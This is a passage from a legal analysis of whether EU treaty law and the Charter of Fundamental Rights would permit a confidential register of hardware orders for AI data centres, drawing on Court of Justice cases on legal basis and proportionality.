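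The emergency act and the Chips Act both rely partly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows common rules to improve the single market. In 2000 the Court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising that had an equivalent legal basis. It noted that banning advertisements on posters and ashtrays did not help trade in those products. A transformer register would be easier to defend if, for example, Germany and Sweden had adopted different reporting rules, or were about to, because a common rule would spare manufacturers from following both. Without such differences, the register would look more like a security measure, and the treaties leave national security to the member states.

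Article 194, which covers energy policy, may be a better basis. In 2010 the Council created a system for reporting energy infrastructure investments to the Commission under a general treaty article on collecting information. The Court annulled it in *Parliament v Council* (2012) because the information served energy policy and the EU should have used Article 194. The EU adopted a replacement in 2014 and repealed it in 2018.

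This case suggests that the EU could require reports on transformers and turbines to help it plan the electricity supply. As with the US energy surveys, the argument would be weaker for requiring reports on chillers, and weaker still for requiring reports to identify an AI tenant.

### Proportionality and the ownership registers

A register with a valid treaty basis would still have to be proportionate. The Court asks whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a less restrictive one would work as well, and whether its burdens outweigh its benefits. It also applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and communications, personal data, and the freedom to conduct a business.

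*WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers* (joined cases C-37/20 and C-601/20, 2022) shows how the test works. A 2018 EU anti-money-laundering law required member states to let any member of the public see who ultimately owned or controlled a company. Entries included the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and size of the interest. A Luxembourg company and an individual owner asked to restrict access to their entries, arguing that publication could expose owners to crimes such as fraud and kidnapping.

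The Court agreed that public access seriously interfered with privacy and data protection, because anyone could build a profile of an owner's wealth and pass it on. It accepted that fighting money laundering could justify a serious interference and that public access might help. But an earlier version of the law had limited access to people with a legitimate interest. The Commission said this was hard to define, and the Court replied that the difficulty didn't justify opening the register to everyone. It struck down public access but left the registers and the authorities' access to them in place.

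A confidential register of transformer orders would interfere with privacy much less than the register in the Luxembourg case. Most entries would concern companies, which can rely on the Charter's data protection right only if their names identify a person. Asking who personally owned each project company, or publishing the entries, would bring the register closer to the Luxembourg one. Publication would also do little for the public, since officials could look for AI sites without it.

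The hardest question would be whether the EU could get the same information in a less burdensome way. Large sites usually need building permits and grid connections, so suppliers would ask why officials couldn't use those applications instead. The EU could answer, as a US agency could, that these records miss early reservations and sites that generate their own power. This argument is stronger for large turbines and transformers than for chillers.

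In the Luxembourg case, the Court also objected that member states could publish additional information the law didn't clearly define. A supplier register should therefore have a fixed list of questions and limit who can see the answers.

Suppliers would probably have less success arguing that a reporting duty violates their freedom to conduct a business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court said that governments may restrict that freedom in many ways for the public interest. It upheld a rule that made broadcasters give competitors access to footage for short news reports and limited the fee to the direct cost of providing access. A duty to report a few facts about each order restricts a supplier less than that, provided the facts stay confidential.

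The EU would also have to let suppliers challenge individual demands. In *État luxembourgeois* (2020), the Court held that a company ordered to hand over information for foreign tax authorities must be able to challenge the order in court, which Luxembourg law had stopped companies from doing directly. The emergency act already requires the Commission to tell a company how to contest an information request, and a supplier register could use the same procedure.
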